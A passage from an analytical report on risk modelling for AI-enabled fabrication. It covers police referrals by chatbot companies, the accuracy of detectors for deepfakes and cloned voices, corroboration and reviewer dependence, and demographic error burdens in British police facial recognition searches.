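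Police in England and Wales have meanwhile become less willing to respond to welfare concerns. Under an agreement called Right Care, Right Person, which forces began adopting nationally in 2023, officers attend mainly when there is a real and immediate risk to life or of serious harm. A report that would bring armed officers to a house in Florida could therefore lead to no police visit in Hull.

### Where to set the threshold

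OpenAI's critics have a strong case for more reporting. People who plan attacks often reveal it beforehand. In a 2019 US Secret Service study of school attacks, about three quarters of the attackers had threatened their target or shared their intentions. The police also know things that a company cannot. In Tumbler Ridge, officers knew about the guns and the earlier visits, while OpenAI knew what the attacker was typing, and neither could combine the two. A company that waits to report until its own evidence is conclusive will probably never get the information it needs.

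Dangerous users are so rare that even a careful reviewer will mostly report harmless people, and the harm to them can last. In 2022, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs a San Francisco father took of his toddler's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google reported him and closed his account. A police investigator found that no crime had occurred but could not reach him, because he had lost his phone number and email address along with the account. Google still did not restore it.

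Fear of being reported may also stop people from talking. Since California's *Tarasoff* ruling in 1976, many American states have required therapists to act when a patient threatens somebody. Edwards (2014) compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because patients said less or therapists avoided the most dangerous patients. The estimate is uncertain because other differences between states could have affected it. Chatbots also differ from therapists, and a user who stops confiding in one may lose little. But if users stop talking because they fear being reported, the company loses the warning signs it relies on.

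At present, police overload is a weaker objection to making more referrals. Suppose OpenAI lowered its threshold until it made 100 times as many referrals, or about 80,000 a year, and each took an officer four hours. The total would be 320,000 hours, the work of about 200 full-time officers across the world. Police visits to 80,000 people would be the greater harm.

The companies' own incentives now favour reporting. After Tumbler Ridge, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting police, and the lawsuits followed. A company is much less likely to suffer for an unnecessary police visit to a user than for failing to report an attacker. Gillooly found that emergency call-takers over-respond for the same reason. Modellers should therefore expect referrals to rise whether or not they prevent more attacks.

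Much of the disagreement comes from treating all reports as alike. A company could pass a worrying but vague case to police as information to compare with gun records and earlier calls, and ask for an urgent visit only when the danger looks imminent. The threshold for sharing information could be much lower than the threshold for requesting a visit, because it harms a harmless person less, provided that police keep the two kinds of report separate and delete the data when a concern proves unfounded. Police don't always delete such data. The Irish police, for example, kept data on people they had already cleared.

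To estimate how much company reports reduce risk in a threat model, a modeller needs to know how often police identified the user, what they did first, and how often the person turned out to be dangerous. Companies usually know only how many reports they sent, because police rarely tell them the rest.

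## Calculating what a check is worth

A modeller who can't get outcome figures can estimate how much harm a check prevents by breaking the check into parts, finding evidence on each, and working out the total. This is better than leaving the check out, which assumes it prevents nothing, or copying its advertised accuracy into the threat model, which usually overstates its effect.

### Four chances that multiply

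A check stops a fabrication only if somebody attempts it, finishes before the institution acts and reaches the right answer, and the person in charge heeds that answer. As a formula,

share of fabrications stopped = P(attempted) × P(finished in time) × P(correct) × P(heeded)

where each chance applies only to cases that got through the steps before it.

Suppose a school buys a tool that recognises 90% of fake recordings. Staff run it on 60% of the fakes that reach them, get a result before the head acts in 70% of those cases, and the head follows a correct warning 80% of the time. The tool then stops 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 30% of the fakes that reach the school.

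The 70% has to be measured on checks that staff began. Staff probably begin more checks on quiet days, when they also finish a larger share of them on time, so a completion rate averaged over all days would be too low.

The formula also helps with spending decisions. A better tool that recognises 99% of fakes would only raise the total from 30% to 33%, but persuading staff to run the existing tool on 80% of fakes would raise it to 40%.

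To estimate what AI adds to the risk, a modeller can do the calculation twice, once without the AI improvement and once with it. If better voice cloning cuts the tool's hit rate from 90% to 60%, the school stops 20% of fakes instead of 30%. AI makes less difference where people seldom check. If staff run the tool on only one fake in ten, the same improvement in cloning cuts the share of fakes stopped from 5% to 3%.

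Most experiments on spotting fakes measure only P(correct). Participants know that some of the material is fake, but people in real life get no warning, as *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out. Whether people believe a message also depends on who seems to have sent it and what it asks them to do. Laboratory accuracy therefore can't be used in place of the whole product.

### What a warning means when fakes are rare

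When fake reports are rare, most of the warnings from a check for them can be wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports are fake, and a check catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine reports. It flags 18 fakes and 49 genuine reports, so only 27% of its warnings are right. Of the 933 reports it passes, two are fake.

Whether this is a good check depends on what happens after a flag. If staff phone about each flagged case, they will make 67 calls to catch 18 fakes, which may be well worth the time. If they close those cases instead, they will turn away 49 people who told the truth.

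Staff can make warnings more reliable by checking only reports that already look odd. If they pick out 100 such reports, 15 of which are fake, the same check will flag about 14 fakes and 4 genuine reports, so about three quarters of its warnings will be right. But nobody will check the other five fakes, so P(attempted) falls to 75%.

Detectors on the market can do much worse than this invented check. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) tested them on difficult, processed images of the kind that circulate online. The table applies the detectors' average rates to the same 1,000 reports, assuming one image per report.

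| Type of detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged | Fakes flagged, of 20 | Genuine reports flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI models that accept images | 52% | 5.6% | 10 | 54 | 16% |
| Models specialised in image forensics | 39% | 18% | 8 | 174 | 4% |
| Conventional image detectors | 28% | 12% | 6 | 114 | 5% |

A warning from a forensic model would raise the chance that a report is fake from 2% to about 4%. This estimate uses average performance, and some individual detectors did better than detectors of a different type. The images were also deliberately hard, so a school dealing with crude fakes might see better results.

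### How well people and software spot fakes

How much a voice check helps depends on what the listener is trying to decide. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments in which people were correct about 60% of the time when asked whether a voice was AI-generated. But they judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. A help-desk agent who relies on recognising a colleague is judging identity, so a modeller should start by assuming that the agent will catch closer to 20% of cloned voices than 60%. Agents who know the colleague well may do better.

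*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played participants recordings of scam calls, some read by people and some by AI. They classified 37.5% of the recordings correctly. But the study also estimated that they had almost no ability to tell the two apart, which should give about 50% on an even mix of clips. "No better than guessing" is therefore a safer input for a threat model than 37.5%. Previous phishing training didn't seem to help.

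Software for detecting fake speech is unreliable outside the conditions it was built for. *AUDDT* (2025) tested one detector on many collections of recordings and found that its accuracy was 96% on one, 42% on another and close to guessing on speech recorded outside a studio. The detector also labelled 82% of real speech as fake when the recording had been enhanced by software. If an employee's phone cleans up background noise, a detector like this could label a genuine recording as fake.

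People's accuracy with images varies with the subject and the program that made the image. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that young adults were right about 85% of the time. The best AI models did better, but were no better than the young adults at predicting their own errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) used the kind of photograph that people submit in everyday disputes, such as a dented car or spoiled food, and paired 200 real photographs with 1,200 AI-generated versions from six image generators. The 136 non-specialist participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only about half the time on images from the two strongest generators.

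Tan and colleagues gave the same task to four general AI models from 2025. None of them called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the images from the hardest generator. A warning from one of these models is therefore strong evidence that an image is fake, but a pass is almost no evidence that it is real. The test included only 200 real photographs, though, so the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%.

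For video, earlier studies collected in *Is this real?* found that people's accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%. Detection software can be very accurate on the kind of fake it was trained on, but its accuracy drops quickly on newer kinds. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) trained a detector on one version of a deepfake collection and tested it on the next, made with newer methods. Its score for separating real from fake fell from 99.7% to 90.2%, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Even at that score, only 35% of the videos it passed as real were real. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), the scores of open-source detectors fell by roughly half when they were tested on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

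The wider literature is no more encouraging about people's ability to detect AI-generated content unaided. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies, 17 of which reported no confidence that people could beat chance. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people beat chance on both faces and voices, but being good at one did not make someone good at the other. An institution that tests its staff on photographs therefore learns little about how well they would detect a fake voice on a phone call.

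Each of these figures needs a date beside it in the threat model, because a new generator can make it obsolete within months.

### Weighing corroboration

A separate source is often better than a closer look at the same recording. The standard way to measure how much a piece of evidence adds is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false

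Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The check in the example of 1,000 reports flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine reports, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. A flag raises the odds that a report is fake from 20:980 to 360:980, which is the same 27% probability calculated earlier.

Suppose an employer knows that one of 100 employees leaked a document. Before any further evidence, the odds that a particular employee did it are 1 to 99. A colleague then produces a screenshot in which that employee seems to admit it. If such a screenshot is 20 times as likely to turn up when she is guilty as when she is innocent, the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

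The employer looks for more evidence. If the company's own server shows that she copied the file that night, and this also multiplies the odds by 20, they become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. But if the extra evidence is another colleague who saw the same screenshot on the same phone, it might multiply the odds by only 1.5. They are then 30 to 99, a probability of about 23%. An investigator might record "two pieces of evidence" in both cases, despite the difference in probability.

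Evidence can also lower the odds. If the server shows that she had no access to the file, a result ten times as likely if she is innocent, the ratio is 0.1 and the probability drops from 17% to about 2%. The fingerprints and DNA that should have cleared Nijeer Parks were evidence of this kind.

AI affects the calculation mainly by changing how likely the evidence is to appear when the claim is false. If AI tools make false screenshots of innocent people five times as common, the screenshot's ratio falls from 20 to 4, and the probability that the claim is true is then only about 4%. A fabricator who also supplies the "second source" can push that source's ratio close to 1.

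Software has the same problem when its sources share an error. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave AI models the results of four tools that detect attacks on a computer network, and made some of the tools report the same wrong answer. With three of the four wrong, a majority vote was never right, and AI models that accepted the results without question were right at most 13% of the time. Accuracy rose to between 84% and 88% when Zhang tested the leading explanations by comparing them with the raw network data, which the faulty tools could not alter. Counting the comparison as a fifth vote instead gave about 53%. When Zhang made the comparison unreliable, its errors carried over into the answers, so an independent source still needs testing.

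### Second checks that repeat the first mistake

Institutions often respond to a failure by adding a second person to check. Nuclear engineers have studied how much this helps for decades, because power stations rely on operators checking one another. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) proposed a set of formulas, which also appear in the final edition of 1983. If *N* is the chance that the second person would miss an error when working alone, the formulas give the chance that they miss it when the first person already has. The table shows the results when each person misses 5% of errors alone.

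| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses it too | With *N* = 5% | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 5% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 9.8% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 18.6% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 52.5% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% |

A modeller who assumes independence when dependence is high will underestimate failures by a factor of ten. Swain and Guttmann thought full independence between two people was "most unusual" and advised choosing the higher level of dependence when in doubt. They expected dependence to be higher when two tasks were close together in time or place, or when the people had similar training and status.

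They illustrated the levels of dependence with a tax return. An accountant who works from a client's figures depends on them completely, and can't catch a believable false expense. Someone who adds up a column of numbers twice in the same direction will probably repeat a mistake, so dependence is high. Adding in the opposite direction the second time lowers the dependence, but the person may still misread a badly written 3 as an 8. In a school, a deputy head who reviews a colleague's decision using the same fake screenshot is in the accountant's position.

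Swain and Guttmann did not measure their percentages. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for them, although analysts have used them for over four decades. Yang and Park rewrote the five formulas as one,

chance of a second miss = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *N*

where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. They then estimated *a* from the errors of students operating a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions it ranged from about 20% to 100%, well above the 5% that the handbook calls low. But each estimate rests on one or two people who failed both actions, and the published examples include no pair in which nobody did, so they may make dependence look more common than it is.

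An institution can estimate *a* for its own staff. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of test fabrications when working alone, but misses 12 of the 20 (60%) that a colleague has already passed. Then *a* = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50%, which is high dependence.

Nuclear analysts disagree about when to expect dependence. Swain and Guttmann treated it as normal between small steps in a task. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, argue that it is the exception between larger, separate events. In their view, dependence comes from a mistaken idea that persists from one event to the next, and new information from any source can break it. Both views are useful for a threat model. When a call-taker wrongly tells officers to expect a gunman, they arrive still believing it. A call from a neighbour who can see the house might correct the mistake, but a supervisor who reads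 only the call-taker's summary has no new information to correct it.

Tan and colleagues found that the four AI models' errors were strongly correlated, so asking a second model would add little. People's errors were largely unrelated to the models', so a person and a model make a better pair. But on the hardest images, the people were guessing and the models caught almost no fakes, so even combining the two would help little.

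### Limits on credit for human action

Engineers who assess chemical plants and fuel depots are also tempted to overestimate people. They often use layer of protection analysis, which lists the barriers between a fault and an accident and estimates how much each reduces the risk. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, sets strict conditions on human checks.

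The report gives no credit to a procedure by itself, since a document can't detect a hazard or respond to it. It also gives no significant credit to checks that staff make only by custom. For a formal check, the analyst has to explain why the checker would notice an error that the first person missed. A supervisor may correctly confirm that a valve is closed without knowing that it is the wrong valve. Without a convincing explanation, the analyst claims no reduction in risk. The report adds that people may take less care when they know somebody will check their work.

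The report allows analysts to assume a failure rate no lower than 10% for an operator responding to an ordinary alarm, and a higher one if the operator is under pressure. The operator has to observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and act in time. Claiming a lower rate requires a formal assessment. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, warns that companies often claim credit for detecting a hazard without considering whether anyone then acts on it. He also traces errors to desk-based analysts who lacked information about how operators did the job. In practice, according to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, some practitioners give operators no credit at all, while others assume they reduce risk more than tenfold.

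A threat model could adopt the same ceiling and credit no ordinary human check with stopping more than 90% of fabrications unless there is direct evidence that it does. Even 90% is generous, because depot operators can rehearse their response to an alarm and don't face someone who adapts to deceive them. The ceiling is a maximum, so it doesn't justify raising a calculated 30% to 90%.

### Using ranges

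A single figure like 30% doesn't show how uncertain the numbers behind it may be, so a modeller can give each probability a range instead.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Finished in time | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Heeded | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the four low values gives 4.5%, and multiplying the four high values gives 58%. The values are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest, so the modeller can have a computer pick a random value from each range, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times. If all values within a range are equally likely and the four are unrelated, about nine in ten results fall between 10% and 35%.

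The four are often related, though. An understaffed office will begin fewer checks, finish fewer on time and perhaps ignore more of the results. The uncertainty is then wider than 10% to 35%, so the modeller should pick the values together, for example by first choosing at random whether the office is well or badly staffed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses this kind of sampling for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It links the steps of an attack in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, and examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. The widest range in the table is for whether staff attempt the check at all, so observing staff would probably reduce the uncertainty more than testing the software again.

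### Attackers who choose where to go

An average can still be misleading when institutions differ. Suppose ten companies use the same call-back rule, but nine stop 90% of fraudulent requests and the tenth stops only 10%. On average they stop 82%, so a fraudster who picks a company at random succeeds 18% of the time. A fraudster who knows which company is weakest succeeds 90% of the time. One who doesn't know can try all ten and has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9⁹ × 0.1).

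Modellers should therefore ask whether the attacker can choose the target. A fraudster who only wants money can go wherever checks are weakest, and so can a North Korean IT worker who applies to hundreds of firms. A pupil who wants to get a particular teacher suspended has to get past the checks at that teacher's school, so the modeller should use the strength of those checks, or the average across schools if the school is unknown. If half of the fraudsters in the example choose the weakest company and half choose at random, the overall success rate is 54%.

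Fraudsters' ability to choose between companies also affects how much credit an improvement deserves. If the weakest company starts stopping 90% of requests but another stops only 20%, fraudsters who can choose will move to that other company, and their success rate will fall only from 90% to 80%. Improving the nine strong companies would not affect these fraudsters, but it would still protect those companies from anyone with a reason to target them in particular.

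### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Many of the inputs are guesses, including how often accounts staff make the calls their employer requires and how often head teachers heed a detector. A critic could reasonably say that multiplying four guesses gives a result that looks like a measurement but is still a guess.

A modeller who leaves out the formula and writes "the school uses a 90% accurate detector" is also guessing, because that sentence assumes that staff always run the detector, finish in time and act on the result. The formula makes these assumptions visible, so someone who knows the school can dispute them.

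A modeller can sometimes reach a decision without knowing all the numbers. Suppose a developer will rely on a check only if it stops at least half of fabrications. If the check is correct 90% of the time and staff heed it 80% of the time, then P(attempted) × P(finished in time) has to be at least 0.5 / 0.72, or about 69%. If observers find that staff attempt the check in 60% of cases, the check falls short even if staff always finish it in time.

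*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends asking experts for estimates where there is no data, then using Bayesian methods to update them as results come in. Suppose an expert thinks that clerks make 60% of the required calls, and the modeller gives this opinion the weight of ten observations, six calls made and four skipped. An observer then watches 40 cases and sees ten calls. The new estimate is (6 + 10) / (10 + 40) = 32%. The expert's opinion still has some influence on this estimate, but after 400 cases it would have almost none.

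Chambers rightly warns that concentrating on numerical estimates can distract engineers from finding ways to prevent the errors. Estimates can also stay in use longer than intended. Swain and Guttmann called their dependence values interim, but analysts were still using them unchanged more than forty years later. A modeller can make this less likely by noting beside each figure whether it is measured, borrowed from another setting or guessed, and what observation would replace it.

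## Working out which groups bear the errors

Even an accurate error rate is an average over everyone who is checked, and the mistakes may fall mostly on a few of them. E-Verify wrongly rejected authorised workers born abroad far more often than those born in the US, and seven AI-writing detectors all wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. The consequences of a mistake also vary. Jason Vernau was out of jail in three days, but Christopher Gatlin, who could not pay his bond, spent 16 months there.

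### Error burden

A group's error burden is the harm that its members suffer from a check's mistakes. For one kind of mistake,

error burden = exposure × error rate × chance that staff act on the error × cost and time of putting it right

Exposure is the number of cases in which the mistake could happen to a member of the group. The last factor includes any irreparable harm.

Small differences between groups at each stage of an accusation can multiply into a large difference in harm. Suppose two groups of pupils each hand in 1,000 honest essays. A detector wrongly flags 1% of the first group's essays, teachers punish 30% of the flagged pupils without checking further, and each punished pupil takes 5 days to clear their name. The result is 10 flags, 3 punishments and 15 lost days. For the second group, the figures are 2%, 45% and 10 days, so there are 20 flags, 9 punishments and 90 lost days.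 The second group loses six times as many days, although none of its three figures is more than twice the first group's.

Staff also make the opposite mistake when they dismiss somebody who needs help. For this mistake, the exposure is the number of genuine reports the group makes, the error rate is the chance that staff treat a genuine report as false or trivial, and the harm is whatever the person suffers because nobody acted. A police force that became more sceptical of threatening messages would wrongly arrest fewer former husbands but leave more women unprotected. A modeller should report the two burdens separately, because a night in a cell and an assault that nobody prevented have no common unit. To compare groups of different sizes, the modeller can divide each burden by the group's size.

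### Wrong candidates in British police searches

The best British figures on error rates by group come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which describes a test of the software that police use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. Researchers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women. The volunteer's own photograph was on file in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, so any face the software listed in those was wrong.

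The laboratory measures false positives as the share of searches of this second kind that list at least one face. This share depends on the threshold, the similarity score a face must reach before the software lists it.

| Threshold | Right person listed, if on file | Wrong face listed: white subjects | Asian subjects | Black subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
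| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a match threshold of 0.80, 10,000 searches for people who are not on file would return a wrong face about 4 times if they were white, 400 times if they were Asian and 550 times if they were Black.

The gap is real, but its exact size is uncertain. The white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so their 0.04% error rate probably rests on a single wrong result, and one more would have doubled it. Newspapers reported that the software was wrong about 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. That is correct at a threshold of 0.80 (9.9% against 0.1%), but the ratio falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.70, while the absolute gap grows from 10 percentage points to 35 and then 57. A modeller who tracked only the ratio would conclude that lowering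 the threshold made the system fairer, although it would put many more Black women on police lists.

When police wrongly match a picture to a custody photograph, the mistake harms the person in the custody photograph, who is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the police's picture. An officer may now regard them as a suspect, and they may never learn of the search.

### Who the police search for

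To work out how many errors each group bears, a modeller needs to know whom the police search for as well as the error rates. The laboratory used arrest figures to approximate this. The table below applies the same figures to 10,000 searches for people who are not on file, on the assumption that anyone wrongly matched belongs to the same group as the person sought.

| Person sought | Searches | Wrong results at 0.80 | Wrong results at 0.75 |
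|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 68 | 2 | 14 |
| Asian men | 724 | 38 | 114 |
| Black women | 101 | 10 | 39 |
| Black men | 858 | 3 | 53 |
| White women | 1,331 | 1 | 43 |
| White men | 6,919 | 0 | 111 |

Multiplying the 959 searches for Black people by the Black subjects' average error rate of 5.5% predicts 53 wrong results at the 0.80 setting, but the table has 13. The average is high because of Black women, whose rate was 9.9%, but most of the Black people police arrest are men, whose rate was 0.4%. A modeller should therefore use the error rate of the people who actually go through the check. Asian men bear most of the errors at this setting, though newspaper coverage of the test hardly mentioned them. Rates for small groups are uncertain, and the 5.3% for Asian men, which comes from 45 volunteers, could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

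At 0.75 the software lists almost as many white men as Asian men, because police look for nearly ten times as many white men. But the population also has far more white men, so the burden per person is still much heavier for Asian men. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that the mix of people sought can matter more to fairness than bias in the software.

### Which threshold the police use

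The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council have refused to disclose the threshold, according to Liberty Investigates. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives the software's success rate "at the operational setting used by police" as over 99% when the right person is on file. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.85 fell short of that rate and 0.80 just reached it, so the police setting is probably 0.80 or lower. If it is 0.75, the figures per 10,000 searches become 240, 1,860 and 2,370.

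The second clue comes from the police chiefs' council, which ordered a higher threshold in September 2024 after receiving the laboratory's findings. Most of the bias disappeared at that threshold, but forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. According to its own documents, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches yielding a possible match from 56% to 14%. In the year to March 2026 the share was 74%, which suggests that the higher threshold had not returned by then, though the two sets of figures may cover slightly different searches.

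Whether the reversal was reasonable depends on how many of the lost matches were right, and nobody has published that number. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only 7 correct matches in every 100 searches for people on file. If the same was true of police searches, most of the 42 results lost per 100 searches were wrong faces, and the forces gave up little. But the laboratory test used sharp, well-framed photographs of volunteers. A blurred still from a shop camera will score lower even against the right person, so the police may have lost many correct identifications at the higher threshold. The forces could have found out by following up a random sample of the lost matches and counting how many led to the culprit.

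Missed matches also harm people, because a burglar whom police never identify may burgle somebody else, often nearby. The laboratory considered only the people in the photographs when it assessed fairness. At a threshold of 0.90, the software failed to list the right person for 13% of Black subjects, 9% of white subjects and 2% of Asian subjects. A defender of the lower threshold could fairly say that Black victims of crime would bear part of the harm from raising it. The council's documents, as reported, weigh bias against "operational effectiveness" without estimating the harm on either side.

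The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not weigh the errors because nobody had told it about the bias. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given its regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. By then, police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year.

### The replacement software

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same photographs. At any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale), the software found the right person every time and never listed a wrong one, so error rates did not differ between groups.

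That is a large improvement, but a perfect score on 401 people doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. The 60 Black women account for about 590 of the searches. Even if those searches had been independent, the true rate could still be about 0.5% with no errors observed. They were not independent, because each woman appeared around ten times.

At a lower setting of 2,010, the software listed a wrong face for 9.1% of Black women and 3.2% of white women. The laboratory found that only the gap between age groups was statistically significant. Its joint test of ethnicity and sex gave p = 0.068, just above its cut-off of 0.05. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not significant, so a system is more likely to pass if the test is smaller. A modeller should enter the measured gap and its margin of error instead of a verdict of no bias.

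The outcome then depends on the threshold. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test leaves the threshold undecided and allows police to consider later changes "as a matter of operational policy". If real images score lower than the volunteers' photographs did, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had in 2024.

The Home Office planned to try the new software in early 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that it has replaced the old software, so a modeller should keep using the old software's figures. Police were using version 5.5 of the old software when version 5.9 was current, and its supplier told Biometric Update that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

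*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) covers the latest tests by America's National Institute of Standards and Technology of software that compares two photographs, as an employer might do to check a new recruit against a passport. Different companies now lead, but the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups remain.

### Whether human review narrows the gap

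The Home Office relies on the trained operator and the investigating officer to stop the software's bias from affecting anyone, but the laboratory did not test either of them. They could narrow the gap between groups by discarding wrong faces, leave it unchanged by discarding the same share for every group, or widen it.

Live cameras, which scan passers-by for wanted people, provide a little evidence. The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025) reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned 3.1 million faces in a year and had 10 false alerts, eight of them for Black people or members of other ethnic minorities. Officers discarded four of the ten alerts before approaching anybody, and spoke to the other six people for less than five minutes each. The report doesn't give the ethnicity of the four people who weren't approached,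 so it is unclear whether the officers' review changed the racial gap.

Even the eight out of ten is hard to interpret. About 46% of Londoners belong to ethnic minorities. If the same were true of people passing the cameras, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 3% of the time. If the police had put the cameras where 60% of passers-by belonged to minorities, that would rise to about 17%.

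Reviewers may do worse with faces of another race. Meissner and Brigham (2001), in *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces*, pooled decades of experiments and found that people were about 1.6 times as likely to falsely recognise a stranger of another race as one of their own race. The effect on police searches may be smaller, because most of these experiments tested memory and an operator has both photographs on the screen. Human review can also reduce racial disparities. The call workers in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap that their algorithm alone would have produced, though they had more information than an operator comparing two faces.

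James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, tested when 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, would shoot in realistic video scenes, using a modified handgun. A separate test showed that the officers associated Black people with weapons. Yet they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones, and about a third as likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects as unarmed white ones. James and colleagues suggest that officers hesitated because they feared the consequences of shooting a Black person. The officers also knew that researchers were recording them.

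Simpler computer tasks, in which people press "shoot" or "don't shoot" at a photograph, have often shown bias against Black targets, though trained police show less of it in their errors than other people do. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) fits such decisions with a mathematical model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose. The suspect's race affected how people interpreted the evidence when they had no prior information, but the effect shrank when a dispatcher had already described the suspect.

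In a threat model of hoax calls, race and dispatch information therefore can't be separate multipliers. Accurate information may reduce both kinds of error. We don't know whether a false report of a gun is equally dangerous for everyone, because the man in Taylor's simulator was always white.

The experiment by James and colleagues measures only the error rate once an officer has confronted somebody, so it doesn't show that Black people bear a smaller burden of police shootings. If police confronted unarmed Black people four times as often per head as unarmed white people, and shot them a third as often in each confrontation, the burden per head would still be a third higher (4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33). Hoekstra and Sloan's study of emergency calls, in which white officers increased their use of force more in minority neighbourhoods, covers all kinds of force, not only shooting. Because these studies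 measure different things, their results can all be true.

### Whose reports staff believe

Failure to protect is harder to measure, because a report that staff dismiss may leave no record. Police do dismiss some genuine reports as false. *A Gap or a Chasm?* (Kelly, Lovett and Regan, 2005) found that British police had classed 8% of the rape reports it examined as false, but only about 3% were false under the police's own rules on what counts as a false allegation.

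The evidence on which groups staff disbelieve is mixed. *Complaining While Black* (Faber and Kalbfeld, 2019) found that investigators of misconduct allegations made against Chicago police officers between 2011 and 2014 were less likely to uphold those from Black and Latino people. These were complaints about the police themselves, and the records can't fully show whether the evidence was equally strong. Donald Black, whose observers rode with patrol officers in 1966, found no racial discrimination in whether officers wrote up a complaint. Officers were more likely to write one up if the complainant was respectful towards them, and less likely if the accused was the complainant's friend or relative. That relationship matters for AI misuse because fabricated messages and images often come from somebody the victim knows.

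People with mental illness may be hit especially hard, because they are more often victims of crime and may not be believed when they report it. *At Risk, Yet Dismissed* (2013), by the charities Victim Support and Mind with university researchers, estimated that people with severe mental illness were about three times as likely as others to be victims of crime. In interviews, many described staff who had disbelieved or blamed them. Interviews can't show how often that happens, but a modeller has no good reason to assume that a report from this group gets the same response as any other.

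Fabricated evidence could make this worse. If school staff or police officers hear that AI fakes are common and become more sceptical, they will probably be quickest to question screenshots from people they already found less credible. No study has tested this, but researchers could do so by showing officers the same complaint from different people, with and without a warning about fakes.

### When the attacker chooses the victim

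Nobody aimed the errors discussed so far at the groups that bore them. But a person who fabricates evidence may choose a target, and will have more success against someone whose denial is unlikely to be believed.

Staff can seldom tell from a denial alone whether it is true. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments on some 24,000 people and found that they distinguished lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Police officers and other professionals did no better. Staff therefore rely on what they already believe about the accused. They might think a fabricated screenshot is four times as likely to exist if the accused is guilty as if the accused is innocent. The screenshot would then raise a 2% suspicion of one employee to about 8%, and a 20% suspicion of a colleague with an old conviction to 50%, a level at which many employers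 would act.

The 20% might be an accurate estimate for people with convictions in general. It becomes misleading if fabricators pick such people as targets, because a target's record is then also a reason to suspect that the evidence is fake. Staff who don't allow for this will treat the record as corroboration, although it has no connection with the screenshot.

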